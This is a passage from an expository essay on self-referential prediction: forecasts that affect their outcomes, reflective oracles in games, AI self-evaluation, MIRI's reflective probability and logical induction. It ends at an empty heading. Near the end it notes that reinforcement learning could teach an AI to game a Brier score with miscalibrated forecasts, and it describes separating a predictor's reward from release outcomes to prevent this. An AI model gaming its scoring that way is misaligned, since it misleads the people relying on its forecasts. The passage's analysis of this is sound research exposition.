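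The word "do" marks an intervention, which means that the predictor treats the release as imposed from outside, not as a clue to what the system observed. Suppose the system releases a 90% forecast of rain. Treated as a clue, the release suggests that the system had detected dark clouds, so the predictor would raise its own estimate of rain. Treated as an intervention, it suggests only that more people will carry umbrellas, so the estimate stays the same. Without this distinction, a high forecast could seem to confirm itself even when it has no effect on the weather.

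Separating the predictor from the software also protects the predictor's training. The question "What is the chance of success if the site announces 1.0?" has an ordinary answer, 0.8, and the same question about 0.6 has one too. The predictor can be right about both, and the design excludes any training signal that depends on what happens after a release. The current predictor's reward therefore doesn't depend on whether the site announces 1.0. Developers can later add outcomes observed after a release to a future model's training data as ordinary observations. Rewarding the predictor and the software together for the final Brier score would make the predictor's reward depend on the announcement again.

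When several numbers satisfy the equation, Bengio and colleagues require the software to choose among them by explicit criteria that people can audit. One criterion they allow is to prefer the number with the lowest predicted probability of a specified harm. Under that criterion, the software in the bank example would release the 10% forecast if the specified harm is a bank run. If 90% were the only self-consistent forecast, the design's rule for withholding harmful predictions would matter.

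This seems sensible for the bank, but it means that somebody is using forecasts to steer depositors. The design moves that decision out of the predictor and into software that people can inspect. Someone still has to decide, which will be harder when people disagree about which outcome is harmful, as buyers and sellers of a stock would. The policy could also undermine itself, because depositors who learn that the newspaper releases the reassuring number whenever it can may stop being reassured, and 10% might then no longer be self-consistent.

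If no number satisfies the equation, the system can release the one with the smallest mismatch. For the ring road this is 0.5, which is 30 percentage points too high by the system's own estimate. Readers won't know this unless the system also publishes the mismatch, so a pair of conditional forecasts might serve them better.

The approach also depends on the predictor's knowledge of how people respond to forecasts. The site can publish only one forecast for a project, so it never observes what other forecasts would have led to. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small artificial situations in which forecasts affect outcomes and adding the results to the training data. It is uncertain how well those results would carry over to depositors.

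### Answering with a set

A capable system might learn to exploit any rule that picks one of several self-consistent numbers. Heitzig therefore proposes removing the choice by having the AI report a set of probabilities determined by a fixed mathematical definition.

Requiring only that the set contain the actual chance once people have read it is too weak a definition. In Heitzig's example of the start-up, where forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% would each come true, the set containing only 10% meets this requirement, and so does the set containing only 90%. These two sets don't overlap, so there is no smallest set that meets it, and Heitzig wanted to avoid having to pick one. The set of all probabilities from 0 to 1 always meets the requirement too, but it is useless.

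Heitzig's stronger definition allows for readers who narrow the answer down. Someone told "between 40% and 60%" may settle on 50% and act on that. Write f(C′) for the chance of the event when people act on the set C′. A set C is strongly self-consistent if

C = { f(C′) : C′ is a subset of C }.

C contains exactly the chances that could result from someone acting on all or part of the answer. It always includes the chance of the event when there is no forecast, because the empty set, which stands for giving no answer, is a subset of every set.

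A smallest set of this kind always exists, by the Knaster–Tarski theorem. If an operation turns sets into sets, and enlarging the input never removes anything from the output, the theorem guarantees a smallest set that the operation leaves unchanged. It doesn't require f to be continuous, so the method works for the ring road, where the earlier existence proofs failed.

For simple questions, Heitzig recommends reporting an interval. In the crowdfunding example, the chance with no forecast is 0.4. If people act on a forecast of 0.4, the chance becomes 0.5, so the interval must also include 0.5. If they act on 0.5, it becomes 0.55, then 0.575, and so on toward 0.6. The recommended interval is therefore 0.4 to 0.6. Heitzig proves that the interval always runs from the no-forecast chance to the self-consistent number that these steps approach, provided that f is continuous and never decreases,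 and that the response to a range always lies between the lowest and highest responses to the individual numbers in it.

The interval from 0.4 to 0.6 is wider than a reader needs, because anyone who acts on a number in it ends up with a chance between 0.5 and 0.6. The numbers below 0.5 are included only because the interval has to reach 0.4, the chance without a forecast.

On the ring road, the chance is 0.9 if the app gives no forecast. If the office acts on a forecast of 0.9, it opens the lane and the chance drops to 0.2, but if it acts on 0.2, it leaves the lane closed and the chance is 0.9 again. If the app gives both numbers, the chance will be one of them whether or not the office opens the lane, so 0.2 and 0.9 form the smallest self-consistent set. The interval from 0.2 to 0.9 would be much less informative. The office can't tell from the set which chance goes with which decision,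 although a cautious office could act on the higher number and open the lane.

A set is less precise than a number, and it leaves part of the decision to the reader. Someone also has to predict how people will respond to sets, which is harder than predicting how they will respond to numbers.

Heitzig's start-up example shows a more serious limitation. Without a forecast, the start-up has a 40% chance of success. Forecasts that start there and follow people's responses drift down to 10% and never reach 80% or 90%, so the smallest self-consistent interval is 10% to 40% and the founder never hears about the better possibilities. Heitzig also offers a definition that requires the interval to include every self-consistent number, which here gives 10% to 90%, and leaves open which definition is better. In Heitzig's model, the start-up has about a 22% chance of success if the AI reports the narrower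 interval and about a 41% chance if it reports the wider one. Whoever chooses the definition, rather than the AI, therefore influences the start-up's chance of success.

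## Agents that predict one another

The drivers and depositors in the earlier examples responded to an AI's forecast but didn't try to predict the AI. When two agents try to predict each other, each prediction depends on the other, and the liar's equation can appear even if neither publishes a forecast.

In a simple game called matching pennies, two players choose heads or tails at the same moment. The matcher wins a dollar if the choices are the same, and the mismatcher wins if they differ. In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) imagine that both players are computer programs with unlimited computing power and that each has the other's source code.

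Suppose both programs are deterministic and both predict correctly. The matcher then plays whatever the mismatcher plays, and the mismatcher plays the opposite of whatever the matcher plays. With 1 for heads, 0 for tails, x for the matcher's choice and y for the mismatcher's,

x = y and y = 1 − x.

Some cases in which programs predict one another reduce to the liar's equation, x = 1 − x. In those cases, at least one program must predict wrongly or fail to make a prediction.

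If each program tries to predict the other by running its code, neither finishes. The matcher runs the mismatcher, which runs a copy of the matcher, which runs a copy of the mismatcher, and so on forever. The economist Ken Binmore, whom Fallenstein and colleagues quote, observed that a program can predict another perfectly by running it, but not while also taking part in the game. If only the mismatcher runs the other's code, it finishes and wins every time.

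The programs can restore consistency by tossing coins. If the mismatcher plays heads with probability q, the matcher wins with probability q by playing heads and 1 − q by playing tails. When q is one half, the matcher is equally likely to win with either side, and the same is true for the mismatcher if the matcher plays heads half the time. Each program can then predict the other's probabilities exactly and still gain nothing by changing its own. Game theorists call this pair of strategies a Nash equilibrium, and it is the only one in matching pennies.

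Under a truth objective that rewards accurate probabilities, each program therefore has a correct answer, which is that the other will play heads with probability 0.5. This answer is not very useful, since someone who knew nothing about the game could state 0.5 and score just as well.

Classical game theory gets this result by listing the players and letting them randomize. Fallenstein and colleagues wanted an agent to predict other players the way it predicts rocks or clouds, as ordinary parts of its environment. This required a consistent way for programs to query other programs that can also query them.

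### A program that does the opposite

A reflective oracle is a mathematical device that answers questions of one form:

> Is the probability that program M outputs 1 greater than p?

In the basic version, M is a program that eventually stops and outputs 0 or 1, and p is a fraction between 0 and 1. M may toss coins, and it may consult the same oracle, even about itself. The oracle's answers must meet these conditions:

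- If the probability is greater than p, the oracle always answers yes.
- If the probability is less than p, the oracle always answers no.
- If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer, and it may choose at random with any odds.

Suppose a program queries the oracle on whether the program's probability of outputting 1 is greater than one half. The program outputs 0 if the oracle returns yes and 1 if it returns no. If the oracle returns yes with probability r, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − r.

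1. Suppose 1 − r is greater than one half. Then the oracle must always answer yes, so r = 1 and the program never outputs 1, which contradicts the supposition.
2. Suppose 1 − r is less than one half. Then the oracle must always answer no, so r = 0 and the program always outputs 1, which is again a contradiction.
3. So 1 − r is exactly one half, and the oracle answers yes half the time.

The last case is consistent because the oracle may answer at random when the probability is exactly p. Its coin toss makes the program output 1 half the time, so the probability is exactly p.

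Someone looking for a revenge problem might try to exploit this randomness with a program that asks the oracle its question twice, gets a separate random answer each time, and outputs 0 if both answers are yes and 1 otherwise. If r is the probability that the oracle answers yes, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − r². This must again equal one half, so the oracle answers yes about 71% of the time, and there is still no contradiction.

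Fallenstein and colleagues prove that a single oracle can handle all such programs at once. They use Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, an extension of Brouwer's theorem that lets one input have a whole range of permitted outputs. The oracle's answer jumps from no to yes at the borderline, but at the jump it may have any probability, which fills the gap where a solution would otherwise be missing. (The traffic office could fill its own gap by opening the extra lane with probability 4/7 when the app announces exactly 0.5. The chance of a jam would then be 0.5.)

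The contradiction returns if a program can calculate the oracle's odds. Such a program could approximate r, output 0 if its estimate was above one half, and output 1 otherwise. Its output would no longer be random, so the oracle would have to answer the program's question with a definite yes or no, and the program would do the opposite. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) uses this kind of argument to show that reflective oracles can't tell whether an arbitrary program will stop, and notes that a similar argument shows that no program can compute a reflective oracle.

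A program can approximate a reflective oracle. Leike and colleagues describe a search that starts with a rough guess at the oracle's answer to one question. At stage k, the search covers the first k questions, gives each answer a probability that is a multiple of 1/2ᵏ, and runs the programs in those questions for k steps to check that the guesses don't break the oracle's conditions. If it can't extend its guesses to the next stage, it goes back and tries others. The guesses converge to the answers of a true reflective oracle, but there is no general way to know how close they are at any given time.

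### From the oracle to Nash equilibrium

An agent with a reflective oracle can choose between two actions, 0 and 1, by asking one question. Let u(0) and u(1) be the average payoffs of the two actions, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent uses a helper program that outputs 1 with probability

(u(1) − u(0) + 1) / 2.

The agent asks the oracle whether the helper's probability is greater than one half, which is true exactly when action 1 is better. If the answer is yes, the agent takes action 1. The helper finds the payoffs by simulating the environment, including the other players. The simulation doesn't go on forever, because each simulated player just asks the oracle a question.

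In matching pennies, let 1 stand for heads. The matcher's helper outputs 1 with the same probability that the mismatcher plays heads, so the matcher is asking the oracle whether the mismatcher will probably play heads. The mismatcher asks whether the matcher will probably play tails. Suppose the oracle always answered yes to the matcher. The matcher would always play heads, so the oracle would have to answer no to the mismatcher. The mismatcher would then always play tails, which would make the oracle's answer to the matcher wrong. The only consistent oracle answers both questions at random, with even odds.

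Fallenstein and colleagues prove a general version of this result. When all the players in a game choose this way, their choices form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle's answers to their questions meet the conditions for a reflective oracle. They also prove that for every Nash equilibrium of a game there is a reflective oracle that produces it.

The oracle therefore removes contradictions without determining which consistent outcome should occur. Suppose two drivers meet on an unmarked road and crash unless both keep left or both keep right. Both keeping left is an equilibrium, and so is both keeping right. In a third equilibrium, each driver chooses by tossing a coin, and they crash half the time. Each equilibrium has its own reflective oracle, and as with the bank-run forecasts, requiring correct predictions doesn't determine which one to use. The proof also assumes that both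 drivers consult the same oracle, so the choice between equilibria has already been made for them.

### Learning how the other player behaves

So far the players have known each other's programs, but more often an agent has to learn how others behave. A Bayesian agent assigns a probability to each strategy the others might be using and updates these probabilities as it watches them. It learns to predict the others if it gives their actual strategies an initial probability above zero, a condition game theorists call a grain of truth. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that if players in a known repeated game satisfy this condition and respond optimally to their beliefs, they end up close to a Nash equilibrium.

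The condition is hard to satisfy because the best response to a list of strategies is often missing from the list. Leike and colleagues illustrate this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which a player always scores higher in a single round by defecting, but both players score higher if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose every strategy on the list cooperates until a chosen round, or until the opponent defects, and defects from then on. Then the best response to any beliefs about these strategies is also on the list. This is no longer true if we add tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move.

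Adding the missing strategy may not help for long. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) explain in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that the other agent then has to take the new strategy into account, which changes that agent's best response. The new response may be missing from the first agent's list, and adding it changes the first agent's best response again.

Leike and colleagues end this cycle by listing every program that can consult a given reflective oracle. The list contains every strategy an ordinary program could follow. It also contains the best responses to beliefs about the list, since a program with the oracle can compute them. An agent can therefore include other agents as capable as itself among its hypotheses.

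*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shares two authors with the 2016 paper. It states that the earlier paper concentrated on games whose rules the players don't know, and so had not fully proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. The 2025 paper supplies the missing proof.

When the players don't know the game, a grain of truth isn't enough. In an example from Leike and colleagues, two Bayesian agents play matching pennies without knowing it. The matcher repeats heads, heads, tails forever, and the mismatcher always plays heads, so the mismatcher loses two rounds out of three. It could do better by playing tails more often, but it began with a strong belief that playing tails even once would lead to zero reward forever, so it never tries tails and never finds out that the belief is false.

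Agents can avoid this trap with Thompson sampling, which means picking a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and acting for a while as if it were true. Leike and colleagues prove that agents that do this almost always end up playing close to a best response. Thompson sampling uses randomness to make agents try actions they would otherwise avoid, whereas the oracle uses it to keep mutual predictions consistent.

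### Agents that also predict themselves

The agents described so far predict the world around them but treat their own next action as a free choice. Meulemans and colleagues study agents that also predict their own actions, so an agent's action can be evidence about what similar agents will do.

This makes a difference in the twin prisoner's dilemma, where an agent plays against an exact copy of itself. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to defect. But an agent that expects its copy to make the same choice cooperates, because it compares only two outcomes, both cooperating and both defecting. Philosophers disagree about whether cooperating is rational. Causal decision theory, which Fallenstein and colleagues' agents follow, recommends defecting because it considers only what an action causes. Evidential decision theory also considers what an action indicates about the copy's choice, so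 it recommends cooperating.

Meulemans and colleagues' agents can infer that another agent is similar to them without being told, because they start by giving more probability to worlds with shorter descriptions. A world with two copies of one program has a shorter description than a world with two unrelated programs.

The paper also offers an alternative to the reflective oracle, called a reflective universal inductor. It answers questions about a weighted average of the predictions of many programs, including programs that consult it. Like the oracle, it may answer at random in borderline cases. When a program runs forever without producing an output, a reflective oracle may treat the missing output as either 0 or 1, which can distort an average over all programs. The inductor leaves the missing output out of the average. But it requires all agents to start with the same prior beliefs,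 and each agent may consult it only a limited number of times per action, so the agent can't plan indefinitely far ahead.

Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents approach a state in which each one acts optimally given its beliefs and observes nothing that contradicts them. This result is weaker than it may seem, because an agent may still be wrong about what would happen if it took an action it never takes.

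An agent may also be able to predict only part of another agent's behaviour. Suppose every second move an opponent makes repeats the move before it, while its other moves follow no computable rule. Solomonoff induction, the classic ideal predictor, averages over all computable hypotheses, giving more weight to those with shorter descriptions. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane showed that it can fail to learn even the rule about every second move. In *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, Kusum (2026) later proved that a version with a reflective oracle does learn it.

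The proof depends on the predictor being one of its own hypotheses. A hybrid hypothesis can use the rule for every second move and copy the predictor's own forecasts for the rest. This hybrid is also on the predictor's list, and the predictor's total score can fall only a limited amount behind that of any hypothesis on the list. The two make identical forecasts for the irregular moves, so any difference in score comes from the regular ones. If the hybrid takes 40 bits to describe, the predictor can give even odds on at most 40 regular moves, plus a constant that doesn't depend on the rule.

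Ordinary Solomonoff induction is not one of the hypotheses it averages over, because its forecasts are harder to compute than those hypotheses. Giving the predictor and its hypotheses the same deterministic oracle makes both more powerful, but the predictor is still harder to compute. Tarski's hierarchy has a similar gap between each language and the language that defines truth for it. Kusum uses the reflective oracle's random answers to close the gap for prediction.

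### What Ann believes about Bob's beliefs

Game theorists also describe players by their beliefs about each other's beliefs, often without using probabilities at all. Brandenburger and Keisler, in *An Impossibility Theorem on Beliefs in Games*, found a relative of the liar paradox that needs two people:

> Ann believes that Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong.

An assumption here is a person's strongest belief, the one that implies all their other beliefs. For example, if Ann thinks that Bob's card could be red or blue but nothing else, she assumes that it is red or blue. She also believes that it is red, blue or green, but she doesn't assume this, because it is weaker.

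Now, does Ann believe that Bob's assumption is wrong?

1. Suppose she does. In her view, Bob assumes that she believes his assumption is wrong. She does believe this, so in her view Bob's assumption is right, and she doesn't believe that it is wrong.
2. Suppose she doesn't. In her view, Bob still assumes that she does, so in her view his assumption is wrong. But then she does believe that it is wrong.

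The argument shows that nobody can hold this combination of beliefs. Ann and Bob can still be rational, since neither has to hold these beliefs, but the result is awkward for theorists who want a model that contains every possible belief. Some explanations of how rational players reason backward from the end of a game rely on such models.

Brandenburger and Keisler prove that every model of two players' beliefs has a hole, which is a statement about one player that is true in some possible case but that the other player can never assume. The statement can be written in the model's own first-order language, which can describe who considers what possible using words like "and", "not", "every" and "some". They call a model complete for a language if it has no holes in that language, so no such model is complete for its own first-order language.

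Counting shows why a model can't include every possible assumption. If Bob has three possible states of mind, Ann needs seven to be able to assume each non-empty set of them. Bob then needs 127 to do the same for Ann's seven, and the numbers keep growing. But a language might describe few enough of these sets for an infinite model to include an assumption for each. The sentence about Ann and Bob is needed to show that, even with a first-order language, every model lacks an assumption for some set the language can describe.

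The result depends on several conditions. Brandenburger and Keisler show that complete models exist if the language has no word for "not", if players need only be able to believe every possible statement, not assume it, or if only one of the two players has to be able to assume every possible statement.

In *From Lawvere to Brandenburger-Keisler*, Abramsky and Zvesper (2010) explain why removing "not" helps. They prove that if enough beliefs were available, every operation on truth values that the language can express would have a fixed point. Negation, which turns x into 1 − x, has no fixed point in classical logic, so if the language includes "not", some beliefs must be missing. Without "not", making an input true can never make the output false, so the Knaster–Tarski theorem, which Heitzig used for sets of forecasts, guarantees a fixed point. Abramsky and Zvesper also extend the argument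 to longer chains of belief, such as what Ann believes that Carol believes that Bob assumes.

Limiting what Ann knows about her own beliefs wouldn't remove the problem. Yamada (2026), in *The Sources of Unknowability and Self-refutation in Epistemic and Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, compares the problem with Moore's sentence, "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is raining." Ann could consistently believe Moore's sentence if she were sometimes unaware of what she believes. But even then, if her beliefs are consistent, she can't believe that Bob assumes that she believes his assumption is wrong.

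Reflective oracles don't provide the complete list of possible opponents that Brandenburger and Keisler's theorem rules out. Their list omits, for example, an opponent that sees the exact probability of each of the oracle's answers and always does the opposite of the more likely one. The hole in Ann's beliefs matters less to a practical agent than to a theorist, because an agent can play most games well without assuming such a contrived statement.

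### Agents with limited time

Real agents have no reflective oracle and can't simulate each other forever, so they have to stop at some depth. Suppose the two programs in matching pennies simulate each other to a fixed depth. At depth 0, each plays heads without simulating the other. At depth 1, each responds to what the other would do at depth 0, and so on.

| Depth | Matcher plays | Mismatcher plays |
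|---|---|---|
| 0 | heads | heads |
| 1 | heads | tails |
| 2 | tails | tails |
| 3 | tails | heads |
| 4 | heads | heads |

A program that goes exactly one level deeper than its opponent always wins. For example, a matcher at depth 3 and a mismatcher at depth 2 both play tails, so the matcher wins. If both programs go to the same depth, one of them predicts wrongly and loses, which is an ordinary mistake instead of a contradiction. Which one loses depends on the depth.

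If its rows are read as rounds of play, the same table describes two simple learners who each respond to the other's last move. Over each cycle of four rounds, each player plays heads half the time and wins half the time, as in the Nash equilibrium. Unlike coin tosses, these moves are easy to predict, and a player who noticed the pattern would win every round until the other changed its behaviour.

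Meulemans and colleagues consider learning of this kind a problem for current AI training. Standard reinforcement learning uses past experience to improve an agent's behaviour, on the assumption that the agent's environment stays the same, but an environment with other learning agents keeps changing. They argue that an agent in such an environment needs to predict how the others will change. This problem seems more common than a strict contradiction between two perfect predictions, because it can arise even when neither agent predicts perfectly.

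Taking turns can remove the circle. If the matcher moves first and the mismatcher sees its move, the mismatcher wins without having to predict anything. Agents that trade or negotiate often act in turn, so each has to predict only the moves it hasn't yet seen. The circle remains when they act at the same time or commit to a plan before seeing what the other does.

In practice, a program that randomizes also needs a source of randomness that its opponent can't read. If it generates its "random" choices from a number stored in its own code, an opponent that has the code can predict every one.

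Conflicts like matching pennies are common. A tax inspector wants to examine the accounts where a company has hidden income, and the company wants to hide it where the inspector won't look. Fraud detectors and spam filters face opponents who try to do whatever the system doesn't predict. Such a system can do better by keeping its predictions private or choosing what to check at random.

Mutual prediction can help agents whose interests are compatible. Meulemans and colleagues point out that several AI agents may be copies of the same base model, and that a language model used as an agent can predict both its own actions and its own observations. Such agents might use their similarity to cooperate, as in the twin prisoner's dilemma. But the proofs assume devices that no program can compute exactly, so they don't show how well a trained language model would predict its copies. Copies given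 different instructions may also behave differently, and an agent that cooperates because it wrongly expects its copy to do the same will be worse off for it.

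## Systems that judge their own answers

Many AI systems evaluate their own answers. A chatbot may check a draft before sending it, or give a percentage for how sure it is. Whether this leads to a version of the liar paradox depends mostly on when the answer being evaluated is fixed.

Suppose an AI has told a user that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and the user asks, "Was your last answer wrong?" Nothing the AI does now can change its last answer, so the correct reply is simply "no". Now suppose the user asks:

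> Is your answer to this question wrong?

If the AI replies "yes", it asserts that this reply is wrong. Like the liar sentence, the reply is then wrong if it is right and right if it is wrong. If the AI replies "no", it asserts that this reply is not wrong. Like the truth-teller sentence, that reply can consistently be either right or wrong, and nothing settles which.

Judging a finished answer is staged self-evaluation, and judging the answer now being given is simultaneous self-evaluation. Only the simultaneous kind can be circular.

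An AI can produce a simultaneous judgement by accident. Suppose it writes ten factual statements and adds an eleventh, "At least one statement in this answer is false." The eleventh is true if any of the ten is false, but it is a liar sentence if all ten are true. The AI can avoid the problem by making a staged judgement instead, such as "At least one of the ten statements above is false."

### Confidence estimates and self-grading

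The confidence estimates that developers train today are not circular. In Damani and colleagues' method, an answer key determines whether the model's answer is right, regardless of the probability the model states. The estimate would become circular only if the model had to judge the estimate itself, for example by stating the probability that this same probability is too high.

Self-grading usually happens in stages too, since the model reads a finished answer before it marks or revises it. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reviews research on how well this works. It defines introspection as a system's ability to simulate its own operations and use the result to decide what to change, and concludes that current language models have only "quasi-introspection". It discusses Self-Refine, a method in which a model criticizes and rewrites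 its own text, with improvement leveling off after a few rounds. Huang and colleagues found in 2024 that models without outside feedback could not correct their own reasoning errors and often did worse after revising. Lu and colleagues found in 2025 that faulty reflection can strengthen a model's mistaken beliefs.

These are ordinary failures, because a finished proof either contains an error or doesn't, and a better checker would find any error. The experiments date from 2023 to 2025, so they are weak evidence about how well the strongest models of late 2026 check their work.

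A better self-model would not remove the circularity from a simultaneous question. Zhang and colleagues build on a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene, which implies that a program can contain and use a complete description of its own code. But a program that ran this description on the same question to predict its own answer would never finish, like the programs in matching pennies that simulate each other.

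### A probability for a sentence about that probability

Giving probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers helped with some self-affecting forecasts, and it helps here too, though only up to a point. Write P(S) for the probability that a system gives to a sentence S, and let G be the sentence

> My probability for G is below p,

where p is some number between 0 and 1, such as 0.3. G resembles the question on Monday's list about the system's own released probability, except that G concerns the probability the system holds internally, whether or not anyone hears it.

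Assume that the system is coherent, meaning its probabilities obey the usual rules. For example, the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1. Assume also that it has exact self-knowledge, meaning it is certain of every true statement about its own probabilities.

1. Suppose P(G) is below p. Then the system is certain that P(G) is below p. That is what G states, so P(G) = 1, which is not below p.
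2. Suppose P(G) is p or more. Then the system is certain that P(G) is not below p. So it is certain that G is false, and P(G) = 0, which is below p.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* gives the example "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." Giving it 29% makes it true, and giving it 30% makes it false. A coherent system that knew its own probabilities exactly would therefore have to give the statement 100% if it gave it less than 30%, and 0% if it gave it 30% or more. Both cases are impossible, so no coherent system that can express such a statement has exact self-knowledge.

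### The reflection principle

In 2013 Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász showed how little self-knowledge a system has to give up. The result came out of a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, where they wanted an AI to be able to trust its own reasoning. They replaced exact self-knowledge with a reflection principle, which holds for every sentence S and all fractions a and b:

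if a < P(S) < b, then P("a < P(S) < b") = 1.

If the system gives rain a probability of 0.7, for instance, it is certain that this probability lies between 0.69 and 0.71, and between 0.6999 and 0.7001. But the principle doesn't require it to be certain that the probability is exactly 0.7, or at least 0.7.

This small gap is enough to remove the contradiction.

1. Suppose P(G) is below p. By the principle, the system is certain of this, so P(G) = 1, a contradiction.
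2. Suppose P(G) is above p. By the principle, the system is certain of this, so it is certain that G is false and P(G) = 0, again a contradiction.
3. So P(G) is exactly p. The principle then doesn't require certainty about whether P(G) is below p, and no contradiction follows.

Since G states that P(G) is below p, the system also assigns probability p to P(G) being below p. If p is 0.3, the system is certain that P(G) is very close to 0.3. It assigns a 30% chance to P(G) being slightly below 0.3 and a 70% chance to it being at or slightly above 0.3.

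G is the sentence "The system gives G a probability below 0.3," and the system gives it exactly 0.3. An observer who can see that probability knows that G is false. The system can't correct its answer by lowering the probability, because G would then be true. A bystander can have the same advantage over a forecaster whose forecast affects its own outcome.

MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* compares assigning probabilities to sentences like the liar with Kripke's approach, which leaves them neither true nor false. Kripke's languages cannot express that a sentence is undefined, and there is no bound on how many sentences stay undefined. The probabilistic approach gives every sentence a probability, and people have to treat most real questions as uncertain anyway.

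### Why such a system exists

The derivation shows what P(G) must be if a system satisfies the reflection principle, but not that any system can satisfy it for all sentences at once. A separate proof shows that this is possible, using Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which is also used to prove that reflective oracles exist.

1. Take any coherent assignment of probabilities to sentences, including sentences about "my probabilities". List all the true statements that place one of its probabilities strictly between two fractions.
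2. Collect every coherent assignment that is certain of everything on this list. There is always at least one, because the list can serve as a set of facts about some other system.
3. Look for an assignment that belongs to its own collection. It is certain of the listed facts about itself, which is what the reflection principle requires.

Most assignments fail the last step. For example, if an assignment gives G a probability of 0, its list includes the fact that its probability for G is below p. Every member of its collection gives this fact a probability of 1, and so gives G a probability of 1 too. The original assignment is therefore not a member. Kakutani's theorem guarantees that at least one assignment passes.

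The theorem applies only if certainty carries over to the limit, which is why the principle uses strict inequalities. Suppose a series of assignments gets closer and closer to a final one. If the final one gives rain a probability between 0.69 and 0.71, so do all the assignments close enough to it, and certainty about this fact carries over. But "the probability of rain is exactly 0.7" may be true of the final assignment and false of every earlier one, so the proof fails for exact statements. It has to fail there, because exact self-knowledge is impossible.

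The proof shows that a suitable assignment of probabilities exists among infinitely many candidates. Yudkowsky acknowledged that it gives no way to compute those probabilities.

The probabilities also aren't unique. *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic* (qmaurmann, 2014) considers the probabilistic truth-teller, "This sentence is probably true," which can be written as a sentence H stating that the system's probability for H is above one half. If the system assigns H probability 1, it is certain that this probability is above one half, so it is certain of H. If it assigns H probability 0, it is just as certain that H is false. The reflection principle permits either probability.

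A system that satisfies the principle can't be certain that it does. If it were certain that it was coherent and obeyed the principle, it could itself follow the three-step argument about G and become certain that P(G) is exactly p. But it would then be certain that G is false, so P(G) would be 0. The Alignment Forum post *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* gives a stronger result, that the system can't assign even a small positive probability to the combined claim that it is coherent and satisfies a version of the reflection principle.

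Good self-knowledge doesn't guarantee good decisions either. A reader of Yudkowsky's post gave an example in which p is 0.1, so the agent gives G a 10% chance. Option A pays 10 if G is false and nothing if G is true, and option B always pays 5. At that probability, option A is worth 9 on average. But the principle permits an agent to be certain it will choose B and to believe that G would probably be true if it chose A. The agent then expects less than 5 from A, so it chooses B. This can happen because the principle, though it constrains the agent's beliefs about itself, hardly constrains what the agent believes would follow from an action it is certain it won't take.

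### A market in paradoxical sentences

*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues at MIRI, supplied an algorithm whose main purpose was to give sensible probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved or refuted them. Standard probability theory can't do this. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), by Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from the rules of arithmetic, so a perfectly coherent reasoner must already be as certain of it as of 1 + 1 = 2.

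The algorithm simulates a stock market. Each sentence has a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and the share's price each day is the probability the system assigns to the sentence. The traders are programs that must compute their orders reasonably quickly. A system counts as a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. If the prices failed to reflect some simple pattern among mathematical truths, a trader could keep making money from it, so the prices must eventually reflect the pattern.

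Each day the algorithm works out how the traders would respond to various prices and picks prices at which their combined orders can gain almost nothing. Such prices exist by Brouwer's theorem, as long as orders change continuously with the price. A trader may gradually buy fewer shares as the price approaches 80 cents, but its order may not jump from a hundred shares to none when the price reaches 80.

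To put a paradoxical sentence on this market, we give it a date:

> On day n, my probability for this sentence is below 0.8.

There is one such sentence for each day. If the price on the relevant day were always 70 cents, every sentence would be true, and a trader could make 30 cents on each by buying a share. If the price were always 90 cents, every sentence would be false, and a trader could make 90 cents on each by selling a share. *Logical Induction* proves that as the days pass, the price on the relevant day converges to 80 cents, or to p in general. It gets so close that no efficient trader can reliably tell which side of 80 cents it will fall on. If the proportion of true sentences settles over time, it settles at 80%.

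The paper compares this to a friend with a precise brain scanner who asks how likely you think it is that "you will assign probability <80% to this claim" at ten tomorrow morning. Your confidence should fall if you become sure the claim is true and rise if you become sure it is false. By ten o'clock you are so close to 80% that you can't tell whether the scanner will show a probability above or below it.

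On these sentences, a badly calibrated forecaster can get a better Brier score than a well-calibrated one. If 80% of the sentences are true and the system gives each a probability of about 0.8, its average score is 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16. A forecaster that always stated 0.799 would make every sentence true and score about 0.04 (lower is better). It would be badly calibrated, because all the sentences it called about 80% likely would be true, and a trader could make 20 cents a share by buying from it. A logical inductor can't behave this way for long, but reinforcement learning could teach an AI to do it, as in the crowdfunding example.

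After day n the sentence is no longer difficult, because the system can judge it without also setting the probability it refers to. That probability is now fixed, and anyone with enough computing power can look at its digits, so the system's later probability for the sentence moves to 0 or 1.

Logical inductors also trust their future judgement, except on paradoxical sentences when they have very precise information about their future probabilities. If a logical inductor is told that it will later assign a claim a probability above 0.95, it generally assigns the claim at least 0.95 now. The exception arises with sentences such as "my probability for this sentence tomorrow will be below 0.5". If the system is told that tomorrow's probability will be exactly 0.5, it gives the sentence almost no chance today, which is correct because 0.5 is not below 0.5. If it is told only that the probability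 will be extremely close to 0.5, it assigns roughly 0.5.

These theorems describe long-run behavior and don't guarantee a good probability for any particular sentence on any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that they can prove only poor bounds on how long convergence takes. The algorithm shows that a computable system can handle these sentences, but it wastes computing power and has no way to decide which questions are worth working on, so nobody would build a question-answering AI this way.

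### Whether incoherent beliefs can be rational

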